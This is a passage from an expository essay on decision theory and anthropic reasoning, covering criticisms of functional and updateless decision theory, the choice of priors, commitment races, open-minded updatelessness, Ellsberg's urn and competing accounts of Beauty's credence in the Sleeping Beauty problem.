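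Guaranteed Payoffs also has drawbacks. Suppose someone who predicts you well offers a bet on a fair coin, in which you win $2 or lose $1. Neither of you can make the other pay, and they will pay you only if they predict that you would have paid them. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = 50 cents. After you lose, you know that paying would lose you $1 and gain you nothing, so under the principle you should keep the money, and people who follow it can never profit from such a bet. This has the same structure as counterfactual mugging. MacAskill could answer that paying is a good habit but still the wrong act on that occasion.

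### Refusing to learn from one's own existence

Schwarz's case Procreation comes closest to the anthropic problems, because the agent sets aside the fact that she exists. She knows that having children would make her miserable, and she has reason to think that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended having no children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells her to have children. Schwarz points out that an agent in her place who follows CDT has no children and has a much better life.

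Suppose a life without children is worth 10 to her, a miserable life with them is worth 4, and not existing is worth 0. If father and daughter are certain to choose alike, a policy of having children is worth 4, and a policy of having none is worth 0 because her father would follow it too and she would not exist. An updateless agent who treats the two decisions as linked also has children, although she already exists and nothing she does can change that.

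The comparison with CDT isn't quite fair, since the daughter who gets 10 has a father who followed FDT. If he had followed CDT, as she does, he would have had no children either. But FDT's recommendation is still odd for someone who is actually deciding. Under FDT, she should make herself miserable because of what her reasoning implies about a choice her father has already made, even though he chose as she would have wanted.

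### Which criticisms reach updateless agents

The other objections to FDT apply only partly to updateless agents. Schwarz objects that FDT requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. This is impossible, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from an impossibility. He asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the *kind* of agent who would choose a certain act, which is at least possible. Dai's version of updateless decision theory has the same problem because it relies on the logical consequences of an algorithm's output. The simpler policy formula avoids it when the problem description gives the probability of each prediction under each policy.

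MacAskill raises a related doubt about what it means to run the same algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and vice versa. The two calculators compute different things if the sign means the same in both places, but they compute the same thing in different notation if its meaning is reversed abroad. MacAskill thinks no deeper fact settles which description is right, so no fact settles whether a predictor ran *your* algorithm. *Functional Decision Theory*, an essay by another critic, concludes that the theory is too underspecified to give real recommendations. That would be a serious problem for an agent who has to work out which other choices are linked to hers, but it matters less for Beauty, because her two wakings involve the same person with the same information.

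The figure of $990,010 for the player's policy also assumes that the prediction responds to the policy, which a good record alone doesn't show. MacAskill imagines a predictor who relies on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Suppose she fills the large box for every Scot and for nobody English, and that 99% of each group choose as she expects. The predictor is right 99% of the time, but an Englishwoman who adopts a policy of leaving the thousand still finds the large box empty. An updateless agent who counts only what her policy or algorithm brings about then gains nothing by leaving the thousand, so she takes both boxes.

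Guaranteed Payoffs applies only to people who are certain of the outcome of each act, such as the player who sees the million. It doesn't apply to Beauty when she prices her coupon or to Alice when she draws a green marble, since neither knows how the coin landed.

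## Which prior should judge the policy

Beauty and Alice can work out their best policies because a fair coin gives them a prior. Outside such puzzles, agents aren't given one. Carlsmith sees the appeal of acting on a policy but doubts that the prior behind it is unproblematic. He asks how an agent can know what to commit to without credences, and which credences it should use. He also asks what happens if the earlier standpoint from which the agent judges the commitment raises anthropic questions too. In that case, the agent would have replaced one disputed credence with another.

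### Two priors over the size of the universe

Suppose two theories of the universe fit everything physicists have observed. If the universe is small, it contains one person in exactly your situation. If it is large, it contains 100, who all decide as you do. Each of them can pay 80p for a coupon that pays £1 if the universe is large, and you want their total winnings to be as high as possible. If *L* is your prior probability that the universe is large, a policy of buying is worth

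100*L* × £0.20 − (1 − *L*) × £0.80.

One person finds the two theories equally plausible. Another thinks a theory loses plausibility in proportion to the number of people it requires, so she gives the large universe odds of 1 to 100.

| Prior for the large universe | Value of buying at 80p | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | +£9.60 | 99p |
| 1/101 | −£0.59 | 50p |

The first should buy and the second should decline, even though they have the same aim, count all the linked purchases, and use the same formula. Armstrong claims that two followers of his theory can pay different prices only if they want different things. This assumes that an outsider's probabilities are already fixed. In the incubator case a coin fixes them, but nothing comparable does so here.

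Someone can hold the second prior without noticing, though it may look contrived. Suppose a physicist who has read all the evidence says that the two theories are equally likely. If she reasons by SIA, her figure already includes a factor of 100 in favour of the large universe, so her prior for the large universe was 1/101. If she hasn't made that adjustment, her prior was 1/2. Anyone who uses her figure has to know whether she made the adjustment. A reader who mistakes her adjusted figure for a prior will pay up to 99p, although the best policy under her real prior is to pay no more than 50p. He has counted the 100 people twice, like the thirder who follows EDT. Carlsmith's last question is therefore a practical one, since people don't say whether their opinions about the universe include an anthropic adjustment.

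Updating agents need a prior too, and ordinary evidence corrects an updateless agent's prior just as it corrects an updating agent's. Suppose a telescope gives a result that each observer is 10,000 times as likely to see in the small universe. What you do on seeing that result matters only to people who see it, so the large universe's term in the sum shrinks by a factor of 10,000 relative to the small universe's. The first person's price falls to about 1p and the second's to about a hundredth of a penny, so neither buys at 80p. Without such a result, their priors matter only because they have so little evidence. A bad prior does more lasting damage when the agent's choice affects worlds in which it would never have made its observation, because no evidence reduces the weight of those worlds in its calculation.

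### Agents created inside the problem

The people in the incubator never occupied an outsider's standpoint. Under Armstrong's principle that outside details are irrelevant, they should act as if they had, while DiGiovanni sees no reason to defer to a standpoint one has never occupied. A designed agent could instead adopt its designer's standpoint.

A comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposes this after imagining a contest in which two people each design an AI. Each AI faces some puzzles alone, then plays a single prisoner's dilemma against the other. A person who would defect in that game would want their AI to defect, but adding an exception for that game seems like a hack. The commenter suggests that the AI should instead work out what response its creator would have chosen for this input if they had unlimited time to write a table covering every possible input. In counterfactual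 mugging, a creator who wrote the program before the toss would have entered "pay", so an AI that first hears of Omega after the toss has a reason to pay.

The answer depends on what the creator knew. If she had written the program on Tuesday, after seeing the coin land tails on Monday, she would have entered "refuse", although the AI's experience would be the same. Another reader called the proposal "pass the buck" decision theory. For people, it isn't clear who would take the creator's place. Parents don't choose their children's responses to Omega, and natural selection has no beliefs that could supply a prior.

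Some defenders of the theory answer that no agent comes into existence just to face a single problem. Evolution, designers or teachers have shaped it, and without some such history it would have no reason to believe what Omega tells it. That is true, and the history explains how the agent came to trust Omega, but it doesn't determine the prior. It leaves open whether the agent should bet as though it hadn't yet heard how the coin landed.

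### How much to set aside

Even an agent with a long history has to decide how much of it to ignore. In counterfactual mugging, it ignores the result of the coin toss. Suppose you also learned at twenty that Omega's coin is weighted to land heads only once in a thousand tosses, though at fifteen you would have assumed it was fair. If *h* is the chance of heads, the expected value of paying is $10,000*h* − $100(1 − *h*). This is $4,950 at the odds you would have given at fifteen, but −$89.90 at the odds you learned at twenty. The agent therefore refuses to pay if it ignores only the result of the toss, but pays if it also ignores what it learned about the weighting.

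You need a reason other than accuracy to remember the coin's weighting but ignore that it landed tails. Remembering the weighting makes your prior more accurate, but also remembering that the coin landed tails would make it more accurate still.

Martín Soto, who has worked on the theory's foundations, points out that there are infinitely many theories between updating on everything and updating on nothing. They can't all be ranked by how updateless they are. If one agent updates on coin A but not coin B, and another does the reverse, neither is more updateless than the other. Telling an agent to "be updateless" therefore doesn't fully specify what it should update on.

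Setting aside nearly everything causes a different problem, which Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) illustrates with a planet of lizards. Suppose your prior gives probability 1/2 to being on Earth and 1/2 to being on Lizard World. The lizards admire updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone who would update if they were on Earth. You lose this reward if you would pay Omega on Earth. The policy of paying gains you an average of $4,950 if you are on Earth, so refusing is better if the reward is worth more than that. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), you should then refuse even on Earth, where there are no lizards.

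Reducing the probability of Lizard World to one in a million helps only if the reward is less than about $5 billion. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world. Solomonoff's prior, a well-known example, gives some probability to every world a computer could simulate. Such a prior includes many worlds with strange rewards, and the agent may end up acting to earn them. Living on Earth for decades doesn't help, because the lizards reward what the agent does *on Earth*.

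Demski considers the reply that an updateless agent departs from the best play on Earth only when it has a good reason. He answers that a reason that comes from the prior is good only if the prior is good. This is easy to miss in textbook problems, because whoever writes them chooses a prior that matches the story and excludes the lizards.

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

The prior is even harder to identify when the uncertain fact is mathematical. In 2009 Nesov proposed a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Suppose Omega picks the trillionth digit without calculating it first, and treats odd as tails and even as heads. Before anyone calculates the digit, odd and even seem equally likely, so a policy of paying looks as good as it did with the coin. Omega then calculates the digit, finds that it is odd, and asks you for the $100.

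Unlike a coin that landed tails but could have landed heads, the digit could never have been even, and a better reasoner would have known this from the start. Such a reasoner was never ignorant of the digit, so by its prior, paying just loses $100. Whether to pay therefore depends on how good at arithmetic the agent is, or pretends to be. Few people would pay if Omega used the fifth digit of pi after the decimal point, which anyone can look up and see is 9. The case for paying weakens gradually as the digit gets easier to work out, with no clear point at which the agent should stop pretending not to know it.

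Soto argues that someone who may meet this Omega has a reason not to learn the digit. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to stay ignorant, because it can learn anything and then act on it as its earlier self would have wanted. The green-room problem supports his objection. In his original version, the coin is a digit of pi. If the copies can calculate the digit before they answer, a policy of accepting only when there are 18 green rooms is worth ½ × $12 = $6, while always refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent will therefore calculate the digit and use it.

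Soto accepts this and restates the problem as deciding when the agent should let its action *depend* on what it learns. This dependence is harder to control for calculations than for observations. An agent can plan its response to a coin before seeing it land, but it has to calculate to plan, and those calculations may reveal facts it would have preferred not to act on.

Dai noticed an example soon after he published the theory. Two similar agents play a prisoner's dilemma in turn. The second agent sees the first one's move but doesn't update on it, so they can both cooperate. But suppose the second agent has enough computing power to simulate the first and calculate its move. It then has no uncertainty left about that move, so its own choice no longer implies anything about that move, and it defects. The first agent can foresee this and defects too, so the second agent's extra computing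 power leaves both worse off. Dai counted the case among several unsolved problems. He had also called expected utility a "temporary placeholder" for whatever turns out to be the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty.

One suggestion is that an agent should update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent always has a reason to think clearly. It still pays when Omega tosses a real coin, and it loses only in cases like Nesov's digit, which may be rare. The distinction also has some basis, since everything else one knows is consistent with either result of a coin toss but with only one value of the digit. Soto replies that philosophers have long disputed whether the two kinds of fact can be sharply separated, and that an agent that separates them may lose out to others that don't. The suggestion seems good for bets like Beauty's, because her coin is physical and she has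 no opponent.

### Agents who race to commit

Opponents make a mistaken prior more dangerous. In a game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) uses a version in which one driver, Alice, faces a perfect predictor. Alice gets 0 if she keeps going and the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. The predictor moves first, after working out how Alice would respond. If she would swerve on seeing it keep going, it keeps going and she gets −1. If she would keep going regardless, it swerves and she gets 0. Her best policy is therefore to keep going regardless, even though she would do better to swerve if she saw the predictor keep going.

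This policy is dangerous if the other driver might always keep going. Let *c* be Alice's prior probability that he is this "crazy" type. A policy of always keeping going is worth −10*c*, and a policy of swerving when the other driver keeps going is worth −1, so she should be willing to swerve if *c* is above 1/10. If her prior omits the crazy driver because she hasn't thought of him, she will commit to keep going and eventually crash.

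Two updateless agents can ruin each other in the same way. Suppose both drivers have these payoffs, and each is 95% sure that the other will swerve on learning that she has committed to keep going. Committing then has an expected value of 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5, which is better than the −1 from swerving, so both drivers commit and they crash.

Macé and colleagues quote an earlier post on this "commitment races problem", which says that agents have a motive to commit before they have thought enough. Waiting to see what the other driver does gives her a chance to commit first. Even thinking about her is risky, because an agent that concludes she won't back down may give way, and she may be able to predict this. An agent that fears this may therefore commit after a few seconds' thought and be stuck with whatever it believed then. Demski has described two updateless agents in this position as racing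 to make the most uninformed decision.

Soto raises the problem against people who expect superintelligent AI systems to avoid such conflicts by being updateless. He doubts that greater intelligence would be enough. Intelligence helps with a fixed task, such as beating a person at Go, but it doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of yourself, and it may not make it easier to bargain with opponents who grow cleverer at the same rate. He compares an updateless agent to a gambler who stakes everything on her opinion of the odds. Agents that respond to what they see may win less on average but survive longer, though he adds that they may also lose most of what they have to opponents who exploit them. He concludes that whether to commit depends on one's beliefs about the other agents, and that agents with different priors will often make incompatible commitments.

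The charge is serious in bargaining, but it doesn't apply to Beauty. Nobody is trying to commit before she does, and her prior about the coin is correct. She can also adopt a policy for her bets without adopting a permanent policy for everything else.

### Letting the prior change

Macé and colleagues propose that an updateless agent should be open-minded. When it becomes aware of a possibility it hadn't considered, it asks what prior it should have had from the start, then follows whichever policy consistent with its past actions is best under that prior. Suppose Alice first thinks of the crazy driver when she sees the other driver keep going. She decides that she should have given the two types equal probability. Under this revised prior, keeping going is worth −5 and being willing to swerve is worth −1, so she swerves.

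This isn't ordinary updating. Alice doesn't treat what the other driver did as evidence that he is crazy, though it plainly is. It only reminded her that there are such people. (An updating Alice would swerve too, but she would do so even if she were sure that the driver was sane.)

A sane predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness because it foresees how she will react. It keeps going to make her consider the crazy driver, and she swerves for −1 when a stubborn Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that in general no rule can be both safe from this kind of manipulation and optimal by the revised prior. They prefer the second property, because an agent that ignores every new idea to avoid being tricked will also ignore the ones that would have saved it.

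Demski applies open-mindedness to old facts as well as new possibilities. He imagines Omega returning every week to ask you for another $100 because of a single coin toss that landed tails. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 in every week in which you would have paid after tails. An updateless agent pays forever because, by its prior, each week's deal is as good as the first. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish after a hundred weeks, when they have lost $10,000 for the sake of a world where the coin landed heads, which never existed.

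He considers a rule under which the agent is updateless about recent facts but eventually updates on every fact. If the delay is a year, the agent pays Omega for 52 weeks, a total of $5,200, and then stops. It would keep paying if Omega tossed a new coin each week. It would also ignore the lizards after a year on Earth.

The critic in Demski's dialogue objects that an agent following this rule would not want to keep it. At the start, paying forever looks better than paying for a year, so the agent has a reason to make itself fully updateless. Demski replies that nobody had proved that a fully updateless agent would want to stay that way, either. An agent that can see how badly a broad prior might mislead it may well want to change. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched some results about when agents preserve their own properties, covering several versions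 of the theory.

Demski's main argument is that people don't know which prior they endorse. Suppose programmers know exactly what humanity values and have to give an updateless AI a prior. They have narrowed humanity's prior down to two candidates, and the AI could find out which is right. If it gave the two equal weight forever, it might sacrifice everything of value according to one in order to do well according to the other. The programmers should want it to learn which candidate is right and then drop the other. Demski thinks that people are in the same position as this AI, and should therefore revise their priors as they learn which one is correct.

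He recognizes that this needs a standard for calling a prior correct, and that accuracy alone can't be the standard, since the most accurate prior about a coin that landed tails gives tails a probability of 1. A related idea is to treat the hypotheses in the prior as parties to a bargain. Lizard World requires a great deal from the others, so a fair bargain might give it less weight. Counterfactual mugging fits this poorly, because the tails world pays and gains nothing. A bargain would be easier to reach in the version where Omega asks for money whichever way the coin lands, since the heads and tails worlds then both gain.

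These proposals are unfinished. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page, last edited by Demski in May 2026, describes the approach as an attempt to combine the advantages of updating and not updating, because an updateless agent "in some senses, does not learn". The approach lets someone move on reflection from a prior of 1/101 for the large universe to 1/2, or from 1/2 to 1/101, but it doesn't determine which prior she should end up with.

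Dai has become less confident in the theory as well. In 2023 he wrote that it had shown decision theory to be more puzzling than anyone had realized, and that he wasn't sure it was on the right track. He originally developed it to deal with anthropic reasoning, and at first it seemed to solve that problem and several others at once. His open questions now include commitment races, logical uncertainty, and whether different approaches to anthropic reasoning really are different preferences and, if so, where those preferences come from. In his 2024 exchange with DiGiovanni, he said he didn't know which of his past or future priors he should be updateless about.

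The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy was more optimistic. She thought that progress since 2009 had supported the theory's main idea, and that some arbitrariness in the prior was unavoidable because no prior does best in every world. Dai answered that he would find "it's subjective" an unsatisfying solution. Someone deciding what to pay for the coupon on the large universe has reason to share his dissatisfaction, since the two priors in that example lead to opposite bets.

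### A range of priors

An agent that can't choose between priors of 1/2 and 1/101 might keep both, along with every prior in between. It then needs a rule for acting on a range of probabilities. One cautious rule is to choose the option with the highest worst-case expected value across that range. For an agent that only wants to win a fixed prize, this means maximizing the worst-case chance of winning.

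Daniel Ellsberg's urn shows why such a rule sharpens the difference between choosing a policy and updating. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player bets on whether a ball drawn from the urn will be red or black, and in this version a yellow ball wins either way. If she bets on black, 60 of the 90 balls win, so her chance is 2/3 however many are black. If she bets on red, the red and yellow balls win, which may be only 30 of the 90, so she plans to bet on black.

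Before she bets, she learns that the ball isn't yellow. If there are *b* black balls, the chance of red is now 30/(30 + *b*) and the chance of black is *b*/(30 + *b*).

| Bet | Worst-case chance beforehand | Worst-case chance after learning "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3, if 60 balls are black | 1/3, if 60 balls are black |
| Black | 2/3, whatever the proportion | 0, if no balls are black |

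She now prefers red to black. She would like tossing a fair coin to choose between them even better, because it gives her a 1/2 chance of winning whatever the proportion. But tossing the coin also departs from her plan, and planning to toss it from the start would have given her a worst-case chance of only 1/2. With a single prior, her preference would not reverse. If she expected more than 30 black balls on average, she would prefer black both before and after learning that the ball wasn't yellow, and if she expected fewer, she would prefer red both times.

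The reversal, which doesn't depend on copies or memory loss, occurs because the worst case for her plan isn't the worst case for what remains of it. Having few black balls did no harm to a bet on black at first, because there would be more yellow balls to make up for it, but they can't make up for it once she has ruled out yellow.

A player who chooses a whole policy compares only the figures in the first column. She bets on black and doesn't switch, so she never trades a guaranteed 2/3 chance of winning for one that might be only 1/3. But when she places the bet, she may have no chance of winning, whereas red would have given her at least 1/3. Her choice also depends on something she knows didn't happen. If a yellow ball had lost for everyone, her best plan would have been to bet on red, with a guaranteed chance of 1/3. Two players with the same information and the same two bets may therefore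 choose differently because of what a yellow ball would have paid. An updateless agent also accepts such dependence in counterfactual mugging, but here there is no predictor to motivate it.

The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff studied in 2007 how an agent with a range of priors could update and still carry out its plan. In their approach, how the agent revises the range depends on the plan it had chosen. For example, a player who planned to bet on black could keep only the priors on which there are at least 30 black balls. Black then has a worst-case chance of 1/2 and red of 1/3, so she still prefers black. A player who planned to bet on red could keep only the priors on which there are at most 30 black balls. This makes updating consistent with the plan, but each player's beliefs about the urn now depend on which bet she had planned. Carlsmith's advice to leave one's beliefs alone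 and make the bet seems preferable, at least as an account of what the players think is in the urn.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy co-developed, is a theory of learning in which an agent uses a set of probability distributions and judges its options by the worst case. The agent keeps a record of what it would have gained in the possibilities it has ruled out. In the urn example, after learning that the ball isn't yellow, it still adds the share of yellow balls, (60 − *b*)/90, to the value of each bet. Black scores (60 − *b*)/90 + *b*/90 = 2/3. Red scores (60 − *b*)/90 + 30/90, which may be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore sticks to its plan without changing which proportions it thinks possible.

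In the universe example, the cautious rule tells you neither to buy nor to sell the coupon at 80p. Buying it loses 59p on average if the prior is 1/101, and selling it to everyone in your situation loses £9.60 on average if the prior is 1/2, so doing neither has the best worst case. Under this rule, you would buy only below 50p and sell only above 99p. That is timid, because buying at 80p is worthwhile on every prior above about 4%, which is most of the range. The range also needs a justification. Ellsberg's player can read hers off the label on the urn, but we have no similar source for the claim that the prior for a large universe should lie between 1/101 and 1/2. Lowering the bottom of the range to one in a million would reduce the highest price you would pay to about a hundredth of a penny.

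## Whether a credence is anything more than a way of betting

Most people who wonder how large the universe is want to know what is true and have no bet to price. An updateless agent has a prior over universes of different sizes and a policy for any bet that comes up, but the policy formula doesn't give her a separate probability that the universe is large given that she exists. Similarly, Beauty can buy a coupon at 60p with no opinion about the coin beyond its chances before the toss. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent is missing anything.

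### Arguments that don't choose between 1/2 and 1/3

In his 2017 paper, Armstrong goes through the usual grounds for preferring one probability to another and finds that they don't decide between halfers and thirders. Long-run frequencies depend on whether one counts experiments or wakings, and so does calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 30% likely happen 30% of the time. Beauty is well calibrated over experiments if she always gives heads 1/2, and over wakings if she always gives it 1/3.

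Intuition is no better a guide. Armstrong suggests that people evolved a sense of "me" because it helped them plan and stopped them from jumping out of windows in the belief that someone else would hit the ground. Our ancestors never had to deal with copying or memory-erasing drugs, so we have little reason to trust our intuitions about them.

The remaining arguments are Dutch books, which count against inconsistent credences. But Beauty can be consistent with either number if her decision theory and her concern for her other wakings fit it. Armstrong takes this to be one of the best reasons for thinking that probability is the wrong tool here. He says that her betting odds can differ from her credence, and also that the arguments meant to show that she must have a credence no longer apply.

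This conclusion is too strong. Consistency arguments rarely determine a credence in ordinary life either. One person may give rain tomorrow a 30% chance and another 60%, and a bookmaker can't guarantee a profit from either of them alone, yet few people conclude that there is no correct credence. Armstrong could better argue that more evidence about the weather would bring those two people closer together, while a halfer and a thirder can share all their evidence and still disagree.

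A reader of *Anthropic probabilities* (Armstrong, 2019) suggested that if tiny copying events happen to everyone all the time, a clever enough person could look back and see which rule had worked. But she would first have to decide whether to count possible years or possible people. Suppose researchers toss one coin a day for a year and copy everyone, memories included, whenever it lands tails. In nearly all possible years, the coin lands tails on about half the days, and everyone remembers that. However, years with more tails contain far more people, so nearly all possible people remember tails on about two thirds of the days.

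### Scoring a belief by its error

One can also ask which credence comes closest to the truth. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, measure the error of a credence *p* in heads as (1 − *p*)² if the coin landed heads and *p*² if it landed tails. They square the difference because the plain difference rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who thinks rain is 80% likely would minimize her expected plain error by announcing 100%, but she would minimize her expected squared error by announcing 80%.

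After tails, Beauty has the same credence at two wakings, so she makes the same error twice. If she adds the errors, her expected total is

½(1 − *p*)² + ½ · 2*p*²,

which is smallest at *p* = 1/3. If she averages the errors within each run of the experiment, the expected value is

½(1 − *p*)² + ½*p*²,

which is smallest at *p* = 1/2.

| Credence in heads | Expected error, summed over wakings | Expected error, averaged within the run |
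|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/18 |

One argument for using the sum is that Beauty should want her opinion to be accurate every time she wakes. One argument for using the average is that she should care only about her present opinion, and the average is her best estimate of its error because she doesn't know which waking this is. Kierland and Monton consider both aims permissible, so they think neither halfers nor thirders are wrong.

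"The average" is ambiguous when the experiment is repeated. *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach* (2025) uses two successive runs to compare three ways of combining the errors. If Beauty averages over all the wakings in both runs (two, three or four in total), her expected error is (5/12)(1 − *p*)² + (7/12)*p*², so her best credence is 5/12. As the number of runs grows, her best credence approaches 1/3. If she averages within each run instead, it stays at 1/2. It would be odd if the right opinion about today's coin depended on how many times the researchers planned to repeat the experiment.

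Not everyone accepts that the two answers are equally good. *Sleeping beauty and the current chance evidential immodest dominance axiom* argues that thirding passes a test based on average accuracy and halfing fails it.

Kierland and Monton favour 1/2 if tails produces a second person instead of a second waking, because they hold that a believer needn't care about other people's errors. They also think that reasoning like a thirder about copies has absurd results. Suppose a thirder gives odds of 1 to 10⁵⁰ to the hypothesis that the whole world splits into a billion copies of itself every second. Her odds for it would grow a billionfold each second, so after six seconds she would be nearly certain of it. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius, a thirder about copies, told them that his prior for the hypothesis was zero. Kierland and Monton find that unreasonable, because someone who starts at zero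 couldn't come to believe the hypothesis even if God appeared and announced that it was true.

Scoring a credence by its squared error is equivalent to betting on it. Suppose that at each waking the researchers choose a price *x* at random between 0 and £1, and Beauty buys the tails coupon if *x* is below her credence in tails, *t*. Her average gain after tails is *t* − ½*t*², which equals ½ − ½(1 − *t*)². After heads it is −½*t*². Apart from the ½, which her credence doesn't affect, she loses half her squared error. Choosing between the sum and the average is therefore the same as choosing how much two identical gains are worth, which is what divided the total and average utilitarians. So squared-error scoring can't settle the dispute for someone who wanted to keep such values out of it.

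### Dai on what a belief is for

Dai wrote in 2001 that anthropic reasoning can't exist apart from a decision theory, because without one nothing would constrain it and people might as well believe anything. After Yudkowsky told his readers to make their beliefs "pay rent" by predicting experiences, Dai proposed that beliefs should do this by informing decisions.

Considerations other than betting also constrain such beliefs. Elga's argument for 1/3 uses a fair coin, a principle of indifference and the ordinary rules of probability, without mentioning a bet. Our judgment of which decisions are reasonable may also be less reliable than our grasp of probability, since people are keen to justify what they already want to do. Dai could answer that the ordinary rules are in dispute when memory fails.

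Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, asks what the weights in a prior measure. On the most familiar view, only one possible world is real, and the weights express beliefs about which one it is. If all possible worlds are real, the weights might instead express beliefs about which one I am in. They could also measure how real each world is, if reality comes in degrees. Dai leans towards a fourth view, that all the worlds are real and the weights measure how much I care about each.

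Dai's reason is that every prior is arbitrary. A prior is supposed to describe total ignorance, yet any particular choice of weights contains information. Suppose you give more weight to worlds that a short computer program could generate. Programs have different lengths in different programming languages, so someone who examined your prior could tell which language you had used, and you would have to explain why you preferred it. Arbitrary weights look like a mistake if they are beliefs, but people may have arbitrary values. Dai recognizes that treating the weights as values makes an already hard problem about values harder.

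One reader objected that he would then choose to care only about worlds where everything goes his way. The reply was that he doesn't care only about those worlds, and can't choose his values for convenience. If someone proved to him that all possible worlds are real, and he still wouldn't put all his money into lottery tickets for the sake of the worlds where they win, then he already cares more about the simple, lawful worlds that a sensible prior favours. The reader called this a good point, but still wondered what he would actually experience, and said that wishing for things hadn't worked when he tried it in his youth.

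The caring view has trouble replacing expectation, as his last question shows. Someone who buys a lottery ticket can ask how much she cares about the worlds where it wins, but she also expects to lose, and that expectation doesn't feel like indifference to those worlds.

### Curiosity and expectation

Carlsmith's case for keeping credences begins with questions like hers. When he wonders whether there is a multiverse, or whether the universe contains a vast number of copies of him, he thinks he is asking what kind of world he lives in, not which worlds would give his choices the highest stakes or what he would have committed to from behind a veil of ignorance. Believing that a dog exists seems to him different from loving it, and he worries that talking only about policies would hide the difference.

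The policy formula does hide Beauty's credence. As the coupon game showed, a Beauty who pays up to 67p may give tails a probability of 1/2 and count two coupons, or give it 2/3 and count one. *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty* criticises thirding but accepts that the two sides can translate each other's language and will agree on every bet. It still denies that taking part in the experiment is evidence that the coin landed tails. Any disagreement between the two sides must therefore be about something their bets don't show.

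Carlsmith thinks Beauty can keep her credence separate from her betting odds in practice. Suppose she is a halfer who follows EDT. She asks to win $20 on heads for every $10 she risks on tails, because she would make the bet twice if the coin landed tails. She can still have a credence of 1/2 in heads as she walks out of the room to look at the coin.

He also gives the best reply to this, which is that her expectation is itself a small bet. If she expects the wrong result, she will feel a slight jolt when she sees the coin, and after tails she will feel it at both wakings. If she cares about both wakings when she bets, she should also care about both jolts, and take both into account when forming her expectation. Carlsmith's only answer to this is "Maybe, maybe."

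Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, develops the same idea. To anticipate an event, he says, is to spend time thinking about its consequences, and to be surprised is to have spent that time on the wrong outcome. If every expectation is a bet in this sense, no belief remains that isn't a bet. But he finds that the resulting probability depends on what the prize is. At each waking, let Beauty choose between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate if a random number generator comes up a winner, which it does with probability *p*. Suppose she thinks that eating the same chocolate twice and forgetting it both times is no better than eating it once. Choosing the coin gives her a chocolate with probability 1/2. Choosing the generator gives her at least one with probability

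½*p* + ½[1 − (1 − *p*)²] = (3*p* − *p*²)/2.

The two are equal when *p* is about 0.382, so that is her probability of heads by this measure. If she thinks two chocolates are exactly twice as good as one, the probability is 1/3.

A better prize might be a happy planet that appears far away, unaffected by anything on Earth. Matolcsi thinks betting for this prize gives the answer 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty, but it doesn't work for the question of whether she lives in a simulation, because it isn't clear whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it. He still uses probabilities for everyday matters such as rain, but when asked an anthropic question, he declines to give a probability and asks what exactly the bet is.

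One of Matolcsi's readers objected that winning bets is different from judging how likely something is, even when both produce the same number. The figure of 0.382 supports the objection. A woman who decides that forgotten chocolates are worthless has learned nothing about a coin, and she would find it strange to be told that she now thinks heads more likely. The reply that expectations are bets shows that Beauty *could* choose her expectations for their effects on both wakings, but not that she does so when she wonders how the coin landed.

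Carlsmith also argues that one often needs a picture of the world before deciding how to bet. Beauty does need a prior, since she couldn't price her coupon without an opinion about whether the coin is fair and the researchers are honest. A defender of policies can grant this and reply that her picture of the possible worlds doesn't have to include a probability for where she is in them. That is enough for a coin toss, but her prior about the size of the universe may already include an anthropic adjustment, so she can't always put off the anthropic question until after she has a prior.

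### Three views of the waking credence

Carlsmith thinks there is a correct credence, although Beauty doesn't need it to place her bet. DiGiovanni, who treats beliefs as more basic than decisions, agrees that there is one. They need to explain what makes it correct, since two updateless Beauties who disagreed about it would buy the same coupons. The natural answer is that Beauty's evidence supports one number better than any other.

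That answer may not yield a single credence. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, asks how Beauty should revise her beliefs between Sunday and Monday to make them as accurate as possible. He counts accuracy on both wakings, because a revision chosen only for Monday's accuracy would make her certain on waking that it was Monday, and after tails she would be equally certain on Tuesday, and badly wrong. He concludes that the best revision leaves her with a credence of 1/2 in heads, though he accepts that her evidence on waking supports 1/3. For Schwarz, the two differ because Beauty is going to lose information and so can't meet the standards for an ideal believer. He suggests that this may explain part of the long disagreement between halfers and thirders.

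Others hold that a credence is correct only relative to a purpose or a way of scoring it. Kierland and Monton take this view of Beauty, and Armstrong had come to a similar view by 2019. In *Anthropic probabilities*, he withdraws his earlier claim that the question has no answer and says that it is several questions, each with its own answer. In the incubator, the thirder's figure is the share of people who are in tails worlds, and the halfer's is the share of worlds that are tails worlds.

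One can also ask what share of the worlds containing someone *exactly like me* are tails worlds. Suppose each person tosses a private coin after waking and sees the result. The probability that a world contains someone whose coin landed the way mine did is 1/2 for a heads world and 3/4 for a tails world, where two people toss. The share of tails worlds therefore rises from 1/2 before the private toss to 3/5 after it. It reaches 7/11 after two tosses and approaches 2/3 as the tosses increase, even though the private coins are independent of the first one.

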